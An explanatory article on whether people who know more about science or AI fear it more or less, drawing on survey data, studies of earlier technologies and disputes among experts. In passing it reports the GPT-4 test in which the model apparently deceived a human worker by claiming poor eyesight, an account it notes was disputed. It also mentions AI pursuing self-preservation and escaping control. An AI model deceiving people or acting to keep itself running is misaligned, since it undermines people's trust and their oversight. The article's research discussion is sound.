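# Does knowing more science make people more or less afraid of AI?

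## What does it mean to ask whether knowledge reduces fear of AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do things that ordinarily require human intelligence, such as writing, recognising faces or planning. People worry about different things when they worry about AI. AI risk covers any serious harm that AI might cause, from job loss and misinformation to human extinction. Extinction risk, which many writers call existential risk, is the narrower possibility that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity. Pollsters, psychologists and AI researchers have studied who worries about AI, and they disagree about whether learning more makes people less afraid.

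One view is that people fear AI out of ignorance and calm down once they learn what it can and cannot do. This is a case of the deficit model, the theory that people fear or reject a technology because they don't know enough about it. The competing view is that people who are calm about AI don't understand it well enough to be afraid.

### Informed people on both sides

Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain argue in *Are the robots taking over?* (2024) that a lack of education about AI, its capabilities and its limits is one of the greatest drivers of existential concern. They say people who have little contact with AI and see repeated alarming media stories will tend to regard it as a threat to humanity, while regular users who know how the tools work will tend not to. They base this argument on other people's findings and did not test it themselves. Two of the three work at a company, Holistic AI,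 and part of their stated aim is to raise public confidence in adopting AI.

Scientists and science writers have said similar things. Vasilaki (2018), a professor of computational neuroscience, says flatly in *Worried about AI taking over the world?* that we should not be afraid, and adds that humans tend to fear what they do not understand. Sometimes the alleged ignorance concerns a single fact. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has told television audiences that GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, tricked a human worker into solving a visual puzzle for it by pretending to have poor eyesight. Amanda Gefter read the transcripts of the test and, in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), calls the story "wildly misleading".

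Yampolskiy (2021), a computer scientist who works on AI safety, argues for the second claim just as bluntly in *AI Risk Skepticism*. Sceptics, in his sense, believe the severe dangers claimed for AI are unfounded or greatly overstated. He thinks many of them have never read the literature they dismiss, and that an intelligent person could hardly study the best of it and stay unconvinced. He admits that he would benefit if his field flourished.

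Both camps recommend education, as Yampolskiy notes. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reports the views of a group of leading AI researchers convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The group doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale, and it suggested outreach to explain why scientists were comfortable. Yampolskiy quotes that recommendation and proposes directing the outreach at the comfortable scientists instead.

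In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalls that the panel found warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Five years later, he says, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had started to work. The dispute was still open in 2015. Sherman (2015), in *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots*, contrasted those scientists with Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, who said he did not understand why some people were unconcerned.

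People with as much technical knowledge as anyone alive disagree about whether to fear AI. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, but Hinton and Bengio are deeply concerned. Neither side can attribute the disagreement to ignorance. LeCun instead blames the fears of many safety researchers on paranoia and on effective altruism, a philosophical movement that focuses heavily on AI risk, while Yampolskiy points to researchers' salaries and stock options to explain their lack of fear. If each side can dismiss every expert who disagrees as paranoid or compromised, no survey of experts could count against its view.

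### Five kinds of knowledge

When someone reports that "better informed" people worry less about AI, or more, the word "informed" can stand for any of the following.

1. Years of schooling. Nearly every survey asks about this. It counts time in education, whether the subject was law or physics.
2. Science literacy: knowledge of scientific facts and methods. Researchers usually measure it with a short quiz, where a typical item asks whether electrons are smaller than atoms.
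3. AI literacy: knowledge of what AI is, where people use it and how it works. Objective AI literacy is a score on questions with right and wrong answers. Self-rated AI literacy is how much people say they know about AI or feel able to do with it.
4. Skill in building AI, which engineers and researchers have and almost nobody else does.
5. Acquaintance with the arguments about AI safety. An example is instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with quite different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running.

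Tested and self-rated AI literacy should be distinguished, because a self-rating mixes knowledge with confidence. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, an overview from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that few surveys test objective knowledge and most ask people how much they know. They also report that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic about it but more concerned about certain risks or uses, a pattern that neither rival claim predicts.

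Skill in building AI is easy to confuse with familiarity with the safety arguments, because outsiders call people with either one AI experts. Yampolskiy compares this to construction, where someone can know all about cement without knowing where to put the emergency exits. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) measured the two separately in a survey of 111 AI experts. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) The survey used one list of terms from safety research and another from machine learning, the technique of getting software to learn from data. The machine learning list included logistic regression and Markov random fields. The experts were not tested on the terms but rated their own familiarity with them, from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well".

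The two rival claims look less like opposites once the kinds of knowledge are separated. Hilliard and colleagues want to teach the public what current tools can do and where they fail. Yampolskiy wants AI researchers to read about what future systems might do. It is quite possible that the first lesson makes people calmer and the second makes them more worried. Both claims would then be right about their own lesson but wrong about knowledge in general.

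### Four kinds of fear

"Fear" can also mean several things. Concern is how worried people say they are, usually on a scale from something like "not at all" to "very". AI anxiety is unease about learning, using or being replaced by AI, which psychologists measure with dedicated questionnaires. A probability estimate is the numerical chance a respondent gives of an event, such as extinction, happening by some date or at all. Support for restrictions is a political preference for a law, a pause or a ban.

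Dreksler and colleagues stress that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do. In a database of about 1,800 questions on attitudes to AI, they found that the vast majority of public opinion questions were about what people think. Much of the research that newspapers report as being about fear therefore measures beliefs and judgements more than emotion.

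People can agree on the probability of a harm but differ in how much it concerns them, and this is most visible when the probability is low. Hilliard and colleagues cite two estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction, 0.38% from superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) and 3% from AI experts, and conclude that the threat is low. A reader who would refuse to board an aircraft with a 3% chance of crashing could accept the experts' estimate and be very worried.

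A person can also be sure that AI will not kill everyone and still be troubled by it. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) rejects the idea of extinction by 2030 but insists that AI is already causing harm and carries many real risks. He would count as concerned in a survey about AI risk in general, but not in one about extinction.

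Support for restrictions is an even less direct sign of emotion. Nearly 34,000 people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and Hilliard and colleagues cite the letter as a sign of mass hysteria. A signature is weak evidence of hysteria, because someone may sign in terror, out of distrust of a few companies, or after calmly judging that some extra testing is worth a six-month delay.

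### The steps to fearing extinction

Fear of extinction from AI, unlike unease about a new office program, requires believing that machines can match human ability, that this may happen soon, that such machines may escape human control, and that the result would be catastrophic. Sceptics differ in which of these beliefs they reject. Yampolskiy's catalogue of their objections includes one to each: superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is impossible, it is too far off, people can always turn the machine off, and it would probably not be catastrophic anyway.

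Experts who are sceptical of AI risk have different reasons for doubting it. Field asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that is better at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists. Of his respondents, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, 35% that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, and 43% that claims of catastrophic risk are generally overstated. Only one in ten of the people he emailed replied, so these figures are a poor guide to the whole profession, but they do show that sceptics don't all share the same doubt.

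LeCun mostly doubts the middle of the chain. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), an article on a Korean news site, reports what he said at an event in Seoul in October 2026. He said that present AI is not clever enough to control humanity, and that progress comes gradually and in many fields, so no all-powerful system will suddenly appear. He also said that with proper safety standards AI is safer to develop than a jet aircraft. These views show trust in engineers, and he can hold them without thinking that machines could never match people. He is himself working towards a new kind of AI that would understand the physical world.

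One proposed reason for rejecting the first step outright is mind-body dualism, the belief that the mind or soul is distinct from the physical body and brain. On this view, a machine built only of matter would lack something thinking requires. Physicalism is the opposing belief that minds are wholly physical and thought requires nothing more.

A person's confidence in the whole chain is the product of their confidence in each step, given that the earlier steps have come true. The numbers in the table are invented. The fourth step is set at 1, as if any loss of control would be catastrophic, to keep the arithmetic short.

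| | Machines can match human ability | It happens soon | They escape control | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| After learning that machine intelligence is physically possible | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.19 |
| After also learning reasons to trust engineers' control | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.1 | about 0.05 |

The first lesson nearly doubles this person's estimate of extinction risk, and the second cuts it to about half its original value. After both lessons the person knows more than at the start, but how worried they are at any moment depends on which lessons they have learned so far. Something similar happens in practice. According to The News' *AI is not as powerful as we think, says mathematician Hannah Fry*, Fry believes that people overestimate what AI can do and underestimate its risks. Anyone she persuaded would think AI less capable but worry more about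 trusting it.

Some sceptics argue that an AI disaster is unlikely because it would take many steps, and multiplying their probabilities gives a low figure. Yampolskiy quotes Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, who objects that doomsday scenarios need "a long sequence of if-then contingencies" and collapse if any one of them fails. That is a fair objection to a single scenario, but Yampolskiy argues that there are many routes to disaster, including an AI that somebody designs to do harm. Each further route adds to the total probability, so a low figure for one route doesn't show that the overall risk is low.

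### How to read a correlation

Most of the evidence on knowledge and fear consists of correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and +1 that describes how closely two measurements rise and fall together across a group of people. At +1 they follow a rising straight line exactly, at 0 they have no straight-line relation, and a negative value means that people who score high on one tend to score low on the other. Squaring the number gives the share of the variation in one measurement that goes with variation in the other, so a correlation of 0.25, the smallest that Field included in his map of experts' beliefs, corresponds to about 6%. A correlation alone does not show cause. Hilliard and colleagues report that almost twice as many regular users of generative AI (the kind that produces text and pictures) as non-users are optimistic about it, and they infer that familiarity makes people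 more accepting. Familiarity may have that effect, but people who already liked AI were probably quicker to start using it. That would be a selection effect, a pattern that comes from who enters a group rather than from what the group learns. A third factor, such as being young or having an office job, may also lead people both to use AI and to like it. Researchers can adjust only for the third factors they have measured. The surest way to tell the explanations apart is an experiment that randomly assigns who receives the information.

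A correlation near zero can also mislead. Suppose, again with the invented numbers, that everyone starts at 0.10. Half learn only that machine intelligence is possible and rise to 0.19, while the other half learn only the reasons to trust engineers and fall to 0.025. Everyone has learned something and changed their mind, but the average is now about 0.11, and a pollster who looked only at that figure might report that learning about AI makes no difference.

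## What happened when the same question was asked about earlier technologies?

By the 1980s, scientists and governments were already blaming public resistance to technology on ignorance. Researchers have since tested that explanation on nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) food, climate change and several other subjects, using quizzes and rating scales much like those pollsters now use for AI. They found that the relationship between knowledge and fear varied by subject.

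### The deficit model

The deficit model dates from a time when scientists and governments in North America and Europe thought the public was losing faith in science. They worried that research budgets would suffer, as Allum, Sturgis and colleagues explain in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (2008). When researchers tested people on textbook science, many knew very little, and their lack of knowledge seemed to explain their scepticism about nuclear energy, microwave cooking and genetic science.

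The model predicts that people who learn more will move towards expert opinion, which won't always make them less afraid. Learning about microwave ovens should reduce fear because experts think the ovens are safe, but learning about climate change should increase it because climate scientists think the problem is serious.

Many researchers who study science communication object to the model. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) summarises their complaints that it places the blame for disputes about science on the public, encourages officials to be paternalistic, and makes it easy to dismiss criticism that is often justified. Experiments in which researchers gave people information have produced mixed support at best for the idea that education removes scepticism. Other researchers think that trust in scientists, regulators and industry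 matters more than knowledge. For example, someone can understand how a reactor works and still not trust the company that runs it.

### A weak link almost everywhere

Allum and colleagues tested the model on the raw data from 193 national surveys in 40 countries, most of them between 1989 and 2004. Respondents had taken a short quiz, with questions such as whether antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria, and given their opinions of science in general or of a particular field. For each survey, the researchers estimated how much more favourable opinions were among people with higher quiz scores, after adjusting for age, sex and education.

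On average, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the quiz (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance from the average) were 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. That difference is small, but it is unlikely to be an accident of which surveys the researchers found. When they added 200 imaginary results of zero, the average effect only fell to 0.05.

The effect varied with the subject. For science in general it was 0.14, and for nuclear power it was not significantly different from that. For GM food it was about zero, and for environmental science it was slightly negative. The negative figure is weaker evidence against the model than it looks, because one of the environmental questions was whether modern science will solve our environmental problems with little change to our way of life. A well-informed person might have good reasons to say no, but that answer would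 count as an unfavourable attitude to science.

The subject of the quiz also mattered. Allum and colleagues found that knowledge of biology and genetics predicted attitudes to GM food better than general science knowledge did. Adding up the coefficients in their model gives an effect of about 0.07 for biology and 0.03 for general science. If AI is similar, a quiz about electrons and antibiotics could easily miss a link that a quiz about AI would pick up.

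Sturgis and colleagues repeated the test on a much larger sample, 149,014 people in 144 countries from the 2018 Wellcome Global Monitor survey. People who knew more about science were more favourable to it in every country except Morocco. After they adjusted for things like income and schooling, the effect was 0.158, close to the earlier 0.14 for science in general.

The agreement is impressive, but the measure of knowledge was poor. It had three questions: whether studying diseases is part of science, how well the respondent had understood a definition of science, and whether they had ever heard of a vaccine. The second is a self-rating. The attitude questions were all about whether science brings benefits, and a person can expect large benefits from a technology and still fear it. Sturgis and colleagues also say they can't determine what causes what.

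### Climate change and group loyalty

Climate change is a harder test for the deficit model because here the model predicts that knowledge increases worry. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) asked 1,540 American adults to rate the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, answer eight science questions and solve a set of mathematical problems. Perceived risk had a correlation of −0.05 with science literacy and −0.09 with mathematical ability. People who scored higher were very slightly less worried, the opposite of what the model predicts.

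People's values made a far bigger difference. Kahan and colleagues used a questionnaire to identify two groups. "Egalitarian communitarians" want a more equal society that looks after its members, and tend to be suspicious of industry. "Hierarchical individualists" accept differences of rank and dislike collective interference in people's decisions. On average, the first group rated the risk of climate change at 7.4 and the second at 3.15.

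This gap was largest among the people who knew most, but it should have been smallest among them if ignorance were the cause. People with higher combined scores for science literacy and mathematical ability worried slightly more if they were egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less if they were hierarchical individualists (−0.12). Pooling the two groups hid most of this because the correlations partly cancelled out.

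Kahan and colleagues suggest that this is rational for each person. One person's opinion has no noticeable effect on the climate, but it can lose them friends. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who worries about global warming may find that coworkers avoid him. Knowledge and reasoning skill then help people find evidence for what their group already believes. The researchers call this their best provisional explanation and say experiments should test it. The correlations within each group are very weak (they explain about 1% of the variation in worry), so knowledge widened a gap that already existed for other reasons.

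Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, looked for the same pattern on six subjects, using 2006 and 2010 responses to a long-running American survey. They compared people by general education, whether they had taken science courses, and their score on a science quiz. On stem cell research, the Big Bang and human evolution, people with more education were more divided, both between political liberals and conservatives and between religious liberals and fundamentalists. On climate change, only the political divide was wider, and that result came from just 141 people.

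On GM food and nanotechnology, which works with materials at the scale of molecules, education did not widen either gap. Both subjects were controversial, but political parties and churches had not taken well-known public positions on them. Drummond and Fischhoff suggest that educated people may know better what their side thinks, or that education may increase people's confidence faster than their knowledge. On nanotechnology, people who scored higher on the science quiz were more likely to agree with the scientific evidence, as the deficit model predicts.

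These findings don't mean that facts usually drive people further apart. *Contested science* reports an experiment in which participants saw evidence about climate change or nanotechnology. Only 11.9% moved further towards the extreme they already favoured on climate change, and 8.76% did so on nanotechnology. Nearly all of that 8.76% already believed firmly in nanotechnology's benefits, so the evidence mostly strengthened enthusiasm rather than fear. This experiment tracked changes in individuals, whereas Kahan, Drummond and their colleagues compared different people at one time. A gap between educated liberals and educated conservatives may have built up over years of reading different newspapers and talking to different friends.

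### Confident opponents of modified food

How much people think they know may matter as well as how much they actually know. *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least* (Fernbach, Light and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of more than 2,000 adults in the United States and Europe, according to CU Boulder's *Genetically modified food opponents know less than they think, research finds* (2019). Participants rated their understanding of GM food and then took a science quiz, which included five questions about genetics, such as whether all plants and animals have DNA. The strongest opponents of GM food rated their understanding highest and scored lowest.

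In most of the sample, people who claimed to know more did know more. But among the strongest opponents, those who claimed to know more tended to score lower. Fernbach and colleagues found similar results with representative samples in the United States, France and Germany. They also found them for gene therapy, a medical use of genetic engineering, but not for climate change. They suspect that climate change has become so political that people's views on it depend more on their group than on what they know.

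Opponents of GM food objected to the finding. Robinson (2019), in *Are GM food opponents stupid?*, complained on a campaigning website that the survey labelled them "ignorant extremists". Robinson is not neutral, but a genetics quiz is a limited test of people's reasons. Someone who opposes GM crops because a few companies own the seeds will not change their mind on learning that tomatoes have DNA. The survey also can't show that overconfidence caused the opposition, because strong feelings about a subject may lead people to rate their understanding of it highly.

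Sturgis and colleagues cite two later papers that extend the idea. A 2022 paper by Light, Fernbach and others links overconfidence to views against the scientific consensus on several controversial issues. A 2023 paper by Fonseca and others reports that people with more extreme attitudes to science are confident in their understanding even when they have no good reason to be. But in Sturgis and colleagues' own global data, people who said they knew a lot about science were more favourable to it, even after adjustment for their quiz scores.

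### Three patterns to look for in AI

Each of these explanations predicts something different about surveys on AI.

| Pattern | Worry as tested knowledge rises | Gap between political or religious groups | Self-rated knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge calms | Falls in every group | Need not change | No prediction |
| Knowledge polarises | Can rise in one group and fall in another | Widens | No prediction |
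| Overconfidence drives extreme views | Depends on which extreme is more common | Need not change | Far above tested knowledge among people with extreme views |

To tell the patterns apart, a researcher needs a test of knowledge, a self-rating and some measure of political or religious identity for the same people. A survey that doesn't ask about identity may miss polarisation.

Greater science knowledge can go with less worry overall and also with a wider gap between cultural groups. Kahan and colleagues also asked their 1,540 participants about nuclear power. Those with higher science literacy and mathematical ability were clearly less worried about it, and these two measures alone accounted for 9% of the variation in worry, compared with 1% for climate change. The drop in worry was steeper among hierarchical individualists than among egalitarian communitarians, so the gap between them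 widened. Education can be related to climate beliefs in a similar way. According to *Understanding factual belief polarization*, highly educated people are less likely than others to reject the scientific consensus on climate change, but their views on it also follow their political ideology most closely.

Polarisation over AI may also come and go. If Drummond and Fischhoff are right about GM food and nanotechnology, knowledge will not divide people along party lines until the parties have taken clear and well-known positions. Surveys taken before and after that point could then produce different results, even if both were accurate at the time.

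The overconfidence pattern could apply both to people who are certain that AI will kill everyone and to people who are certain that it never could. Either group may know less about AI than they think, so researchers who looked for overconfidence only among frightened people would miss half of what the theory predicts.

### No answer key for extinction risk

In all of these studies of climate change and GM food, researchers could compare people's opinions with a scientific consensus. *The nature and origins of political polarization over science* treats the claim that humans are causing global warming as scientific knowledge because scholars agree on it. Drummond and Fischhoff chose their six topics because they could score the answers against scientific evidence. They scored worry this way too, counting greater concern about climate change as more consistent with the evidence.

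Nobody can score worry about extinction from AI in this way because there is no expert consensus to score it against. LeCun, for example, disagrees with his fellow prize-winners Hinton and Bengio about the risk. The deficit model predicts that people who learn more will move towards expert opinion, so it can't predict which way they will move when experts disagree. A survey might find that worried people know less about AI than unworried people, or the reverse, but that wouldn't show that either group was wrong about the risk.

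Researchers can still mark some beliefs about AI as right or wrong, including beliefs about what existing systems do, but they have to be careful that the quiz doesn't also measure fear. In *Understanding public perceptions of revolutionary technology*, Wen and Chen gave a sixteen-mark quiz to 502 people in Taiwan in February 2020. People lost a mark for saying that AI could at present "take over the world", and another for saying it could control their mind. Both answers were wrong about the AI of 2020. But Wen and Chen measured perceived risk partly by asking whether AI would threaten human society, and people who fear a takeover seem more likely to make both mistakes. If so, some of any link between low scores and high fear would come from the quiz itself.

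Science literacy may still be useful when experts disagree. In the experiment reported in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, participants rated how much they believed a scientific claim that someone else disputed. On average, they believed it less when the person disputing it was an expert in the field, and less when that person had no vested interest, but only participants with greater science literacy took these differences into account. Knowing more science might therefore change whom people listen to about AI without changing how worried they are on average.

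## Do people with more schooling or science knowledge worry less about AI?

Americans with more schooling are a little less likely to be mainly worried about AI, but they don't rate its risks any lower. Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025 (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*). Respondents said whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. They also rated AI's risks and benefits for society separately.

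| Education | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned | Rate risks high | Unsure about risks | Rate benefits high | Unsure about benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postgraduate degree | 43% | 14% | 61% | 5% | 33% | 7% |
| College degree | 46% | 14% | 62% | 5% | 32% | 8% |
| Some college | 53% | 8% | 60% | 9% | 23% | 15% |
| High school or less | 54% | 9% | 51% | 17% | 20% | 22% |

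People with a high school education or less were 11 percentage points more likely than postgraduates to be mainly concerned about AI. The gap is too large to be due to chance, since each group's margin of error was between 3 and 4 points.

The people with the least schooling were the least likely to rate the risks high, but apparently because many of them were unsure, not because they thought the risks were lower. Among people who did give a rating, 62% of those with a high school education or less rated the risks high, compared with 65% of postgraduates, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Leaving out the unsure assumes that they would have split like everyone else if pressed. The same calculation for benefits gives 26% and 35%, so that gap remains.

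These results are compatible because the question about concern and excitement measures whether one outweighs the other. A nurse who thinks AI is dangerous but also expects it to catch more cancers may answer "equally concerned and excited". She is no less worried than a colleague who sees only the danger, but only the colleague counts as mainly concerned.

German data suggest that perceived benefits matter a great deal to this kind of overall judgement. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) had 1,100 people rate short statements about what AI might do within ten years. Perceived benefit predicted how positively people felt about each development more strongly than perceived risk did, with weights of 0.71 and −0.50. They also note that researchers studying other technologies have often found that people who see large benefits tend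 to see small risks. American graduates as a group don't fit that pattern, since they see more benefits than other people but about the same risks.

Postgraduates are also more likely to want more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Kennedy and colleagues found that 69% of them did, compared with 51% of people with a high school education or less. Again, part of the difference is that 31% of the people with less schooling were unsure.

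### Education and awareness in 25 countries

Pew asked people in 25 countries the same question about concern and excitement in the first half of 2025. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned in about half of the countries. This gives some support to the idea that more schooling goes with less worry, but the pattern isn't universal.

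"Less education" also meant different things in different countries. In high-income countries, Poushter and colleagues put everyone without education beyond secondary school in the lower group. In middle-income countries, they put people who had completed upper secondary school in the higher group. Someone who left education at 18 would therefore count as less educated in Germany but more educated in India. This makes sense for comparing people within a country, but it means the survey can't show the effect of a given number of years at school.

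In several of the countries where less educated people were more concerned about AI, they were also less likely to answer the question. Pew counts people who gave no answer in the total, which lowers a group's percentages for both concern and excitement. The gap in concern among people who did answer may therefore be larger than the published one.

Poushter and colleagues also compared people by how much they had heard about AI. In many countries, those who had heard a lot were more likely to be mainly excited about it. In South Korea, for example, 39% of them were, compared with 19% of people who had heard a little.

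Better-informed countries, however, do not seem to worry less about AI. People in richer countries had generally heard more about it, with a correlation of 0.81 between a country's income per person and the share of its people who had heard a lot. The share who had heard a lot also correlated with the share who were mainly concerned, at about 0.36. This falls to about 0.23 when people who gave no answer about their feelings, about a quarter of the sample in India, are left out. With only 25 countries, either of these last two correlations could be due to chance.

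Awareness of AI and concern about it vary a lot between countries. In Japan, 53% of people had heard a lot about AI and 28% were mainly concerned about it. In the United States, 47% had heard a lot and 50% were mainly concerned. Brazil had almost as much concern as the United States (48%) but far less awareness (22%). Most of these differences in concern must come from something other than awareness.

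An earlier survey of more than 10,000 people in eight countries also found more worry in the richer ones (Kelley and others, 2021, as described by Brauner and colleagues). Worry was prominent in the United States, Canada and Australia, and excitement was stronger in India, Brazil and Nigeria. Brazil has since become one of the most concerned countries in Pew's data, although the two surveys used different questions.

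### Income, age, gender and work

Kennedy and colleagues did not adjust the American percentages by education for income, age or gender, so some of the 11-point gap may be due to those factors rather than to what people learned at school.

Income is a likely confounder, a third factor that creates or hides a link between two others. People with degrees tend to earn more, and well-off people have savings to fall back on if AI disrupts their work. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026. In that survey, 33% of people with upper incomes expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 40% of people with lower incomes. The gap is wider when people who were unsure are excluded, at 36% compared with 49%. If well-paid people without degrees are just as hopeful as well-paid graduates,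 much of the apparent effect of education could come from income.

Age is harder to adjust for because its relation to worry depends on the question and the date. In June 2025, 47% of Americans under 30 were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 56% of those aged 65 and over. Eight months later, Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of people under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 35% of those aged 65 and over. In countries where older people had fewer chances to study, an age gap in worry can look like an education gap. In Greece, for instance, 59% of people aged 50 and over were mainly concerned, compared with 18% of those under 35.

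Women worry more about AI than men do, by 55% to 45% in June 2025. That gap is almost as large as the one between the most and least educated Americans. But gender could explain the education gap only if men had much more schooling than women, and in the United States they don't.

People's jobs may matter too, though it is hard to guess whether they make graduates more or less worried. Graduates are more likely to do office work, where AI can save them time but may also replace them. A translator and a dentist with the same amount of education could have very different reasons to worry. Kennedy and colleagues give no figures by occupation.

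People who think they interact with AI more often were less likely to be mainly concerned about it. The share was 42% among those who interacted with it several times a day or more, 45% among those in the middle group, and 62% among those who did so less than several times a week. Almost half of postgraduates (46%) were in the most frequent group, compared with 20% of people with a high school education or less.

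Suppose that people who use AI equally often are equally worried, whatever their schooling. Given how often each group uses AI, about 47% of postgraduates and 53% of people with a high school education or less would then be mainly concerned. This rough estimate gives a gap of 6 points, a little over half of the real one.

Schooling may account for more than the other half. A degree may lead to a job that involves AI, and using AI every day may then make a person calmer. In that case, use is part of how education reduces worry, and adjusting for it would hide a real effect. Calm people may also choose to use AI more. A single survey can't distinguish these possibilities.

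Gottfried and colleagues did adjust for gender, age, income and education when they compared racial and ethnic groups, and Asian Americans were still more favourable to AI than other groups. Asian Americans had also heard the most about AI (68% had heard a lot), and 24% of them expected it to harm society. Adults under 30 had heard almost as much (61% had heard a lot), but 48% of them expected harm.

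### Science news and knowledge in Taiwan

None of the Pew figures above involves a test of science knowledge. Wen and Chen came closer by including a quiz on AI in their survey of 502 people in Taiwan. They adjusted for education, age, gender, employment and several other factors. They also measured how much attention people paid to science news on television, in newspapers and on social media.

Education did not significantly predict how risky or how beneficial people thought AI was, and neither did age, gender or employment. But 79% of the participants had a degree, and the researchers recruited them from their own institution's database and included only people who had used AI. If the main difference is between graduates and people who left school early, as in the American figures, the difference could easily go undetected in a sample with so few early leavers.

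People who followed science news more closely or scored higher on the quiz saw more benefits in AI, but Wen and Chen report no link between either of these and lower perceived risk. People with higher quiz scores also supported regulating AI more. This resembles the American results, where graduates saw more benefits and were more likely to want control. In Taiwan, people who believed they knew a lot about AI did see less risk in it, but Wen and Chen warn that such people may underestimate the risks if they overrate their knowledge.

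The quiz was a weak measure even apart from the items about AI taking over the world. The average score was 8.39 out of 16, roughly what a person could get by guessing. The survey also dates from February 2020, almost three years before the release of ChatGPT. At the time, the AI that participants knew was mostly spam filters, predictive search and shopping recommendations. Knowing what those systems could do might be more reassuring than knowing what later systems can do.

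Wen and Chen describe an earlier study of their own in which people who followed science news closely tended to trust AI but also perceived more risk. Those who had little faith in government and corporations also distrusted AI scientists.

People's field of study may matter as much as their years of schooling. Wen and Chen cite a 2018 survey by Gherheș and Obrad in which science students tended to be optimistic about advanced AI. Humanities students were more cautious, partly because they were unsure how it would affect their careers. The difference may therefore come from job prospects rather than science knowledge, since students who expect to build AI have better prospects than those who expect to compete with it for work.

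Wen and Chen found that politics had less influence than they had expected. They rated people from conservative to liberal by their opinions on eight Taiwanese controversies, including same-sex marriage and a nuclear power station. More liberal people saw less risk in AI, but politics made no significant difference to how beneficial people thought it was.

In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats in the United States were mainly concerned about AI. Gottfried and colleagues found a small gap in February 2026, with 43% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expecting AI to harm society. The parties differ more on whether the government can regulate AI. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence that it can fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose by 20 points to 74%. Such a quick reversal probably has more to do with the change of president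 than with anything people learned about AI.

If knowledge polarises opinion, as it seems to on climate change, the gap between the parties should be widest among graduates. Kennedy and colleagues give figures by education and by party, but not by both together, so we don't know whether this is true.

### Why awareness and worry rose together

Over the past few years, Americans have both heard more about AI and become more worried about it. These trends alone don't show that people worry more as they learn more. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports the most recent figures on worry. In its June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned.

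| Year | Heard a lot about AI | Mainly concerned: all adults | Under 30 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | 37% | 31% | 43% |
| 2022 | 26% | 38% | 29% | 45% |
| 2023 | 33% | 52% | 42% | 61% |
| 2024 | 40% | 51% | 39% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 50% | 47% | 56% |
| 2026 | 48% | 52% | 55% | 59% |

The timing doesn't fit well with the idea that hearing about AI makes people worry. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of people who had heard a lot about AI rose by 7 points, and the share who were mainly concerned rose by 14. Over the next two years, the share who had heard a lot rose by another 14 points, but concern fell slightly.

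AI also changed. ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, and within a few years AI systems were writing essays and imitating voices, which most people had never seen them do. So people in 2023 had heard more about AI than people in 2022, but about a different technology. The tone of the news may have changed as well. Brauner and colleagues cite a study of newspaper headlines by Sanguinetti and Palomo, which found that coverage grew and became more negative after ChatGPT's release. Someone who reads many alarming headlines can have "heard a lot" about AI without understanding it any better.

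The makeup of the group that had heard a lot about AI probably changed too. In 2022 they were a quarter of the population, and many must have been enthusiasts who had sought out the subject. By 2025 they were almost half, including people who had heard about AI from an employer or a worried parent. The group's average opinion could have become gloomier even if none of the original enthusiasts had changed their minds. To find out whether hearing more about AI changes people's opinions, a researcher would have to follow the same people over time and compare those who heard more with those who didn't.

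Young adults provide the best evidence that hearing more about AI is linked to greater concern about it. From 2022 to 2025, the share of people under 30 who had heard a lot about AI rose by 29 points, compared with 13 points among people aged 65 and over. Concern also rose more among the young, by 18 points compared with 11. But young people's awareness then hardly changed between June 2025 and February 2026 (62% and 61%), while their concern rose from 47% in June 2025 to 55% a year later.

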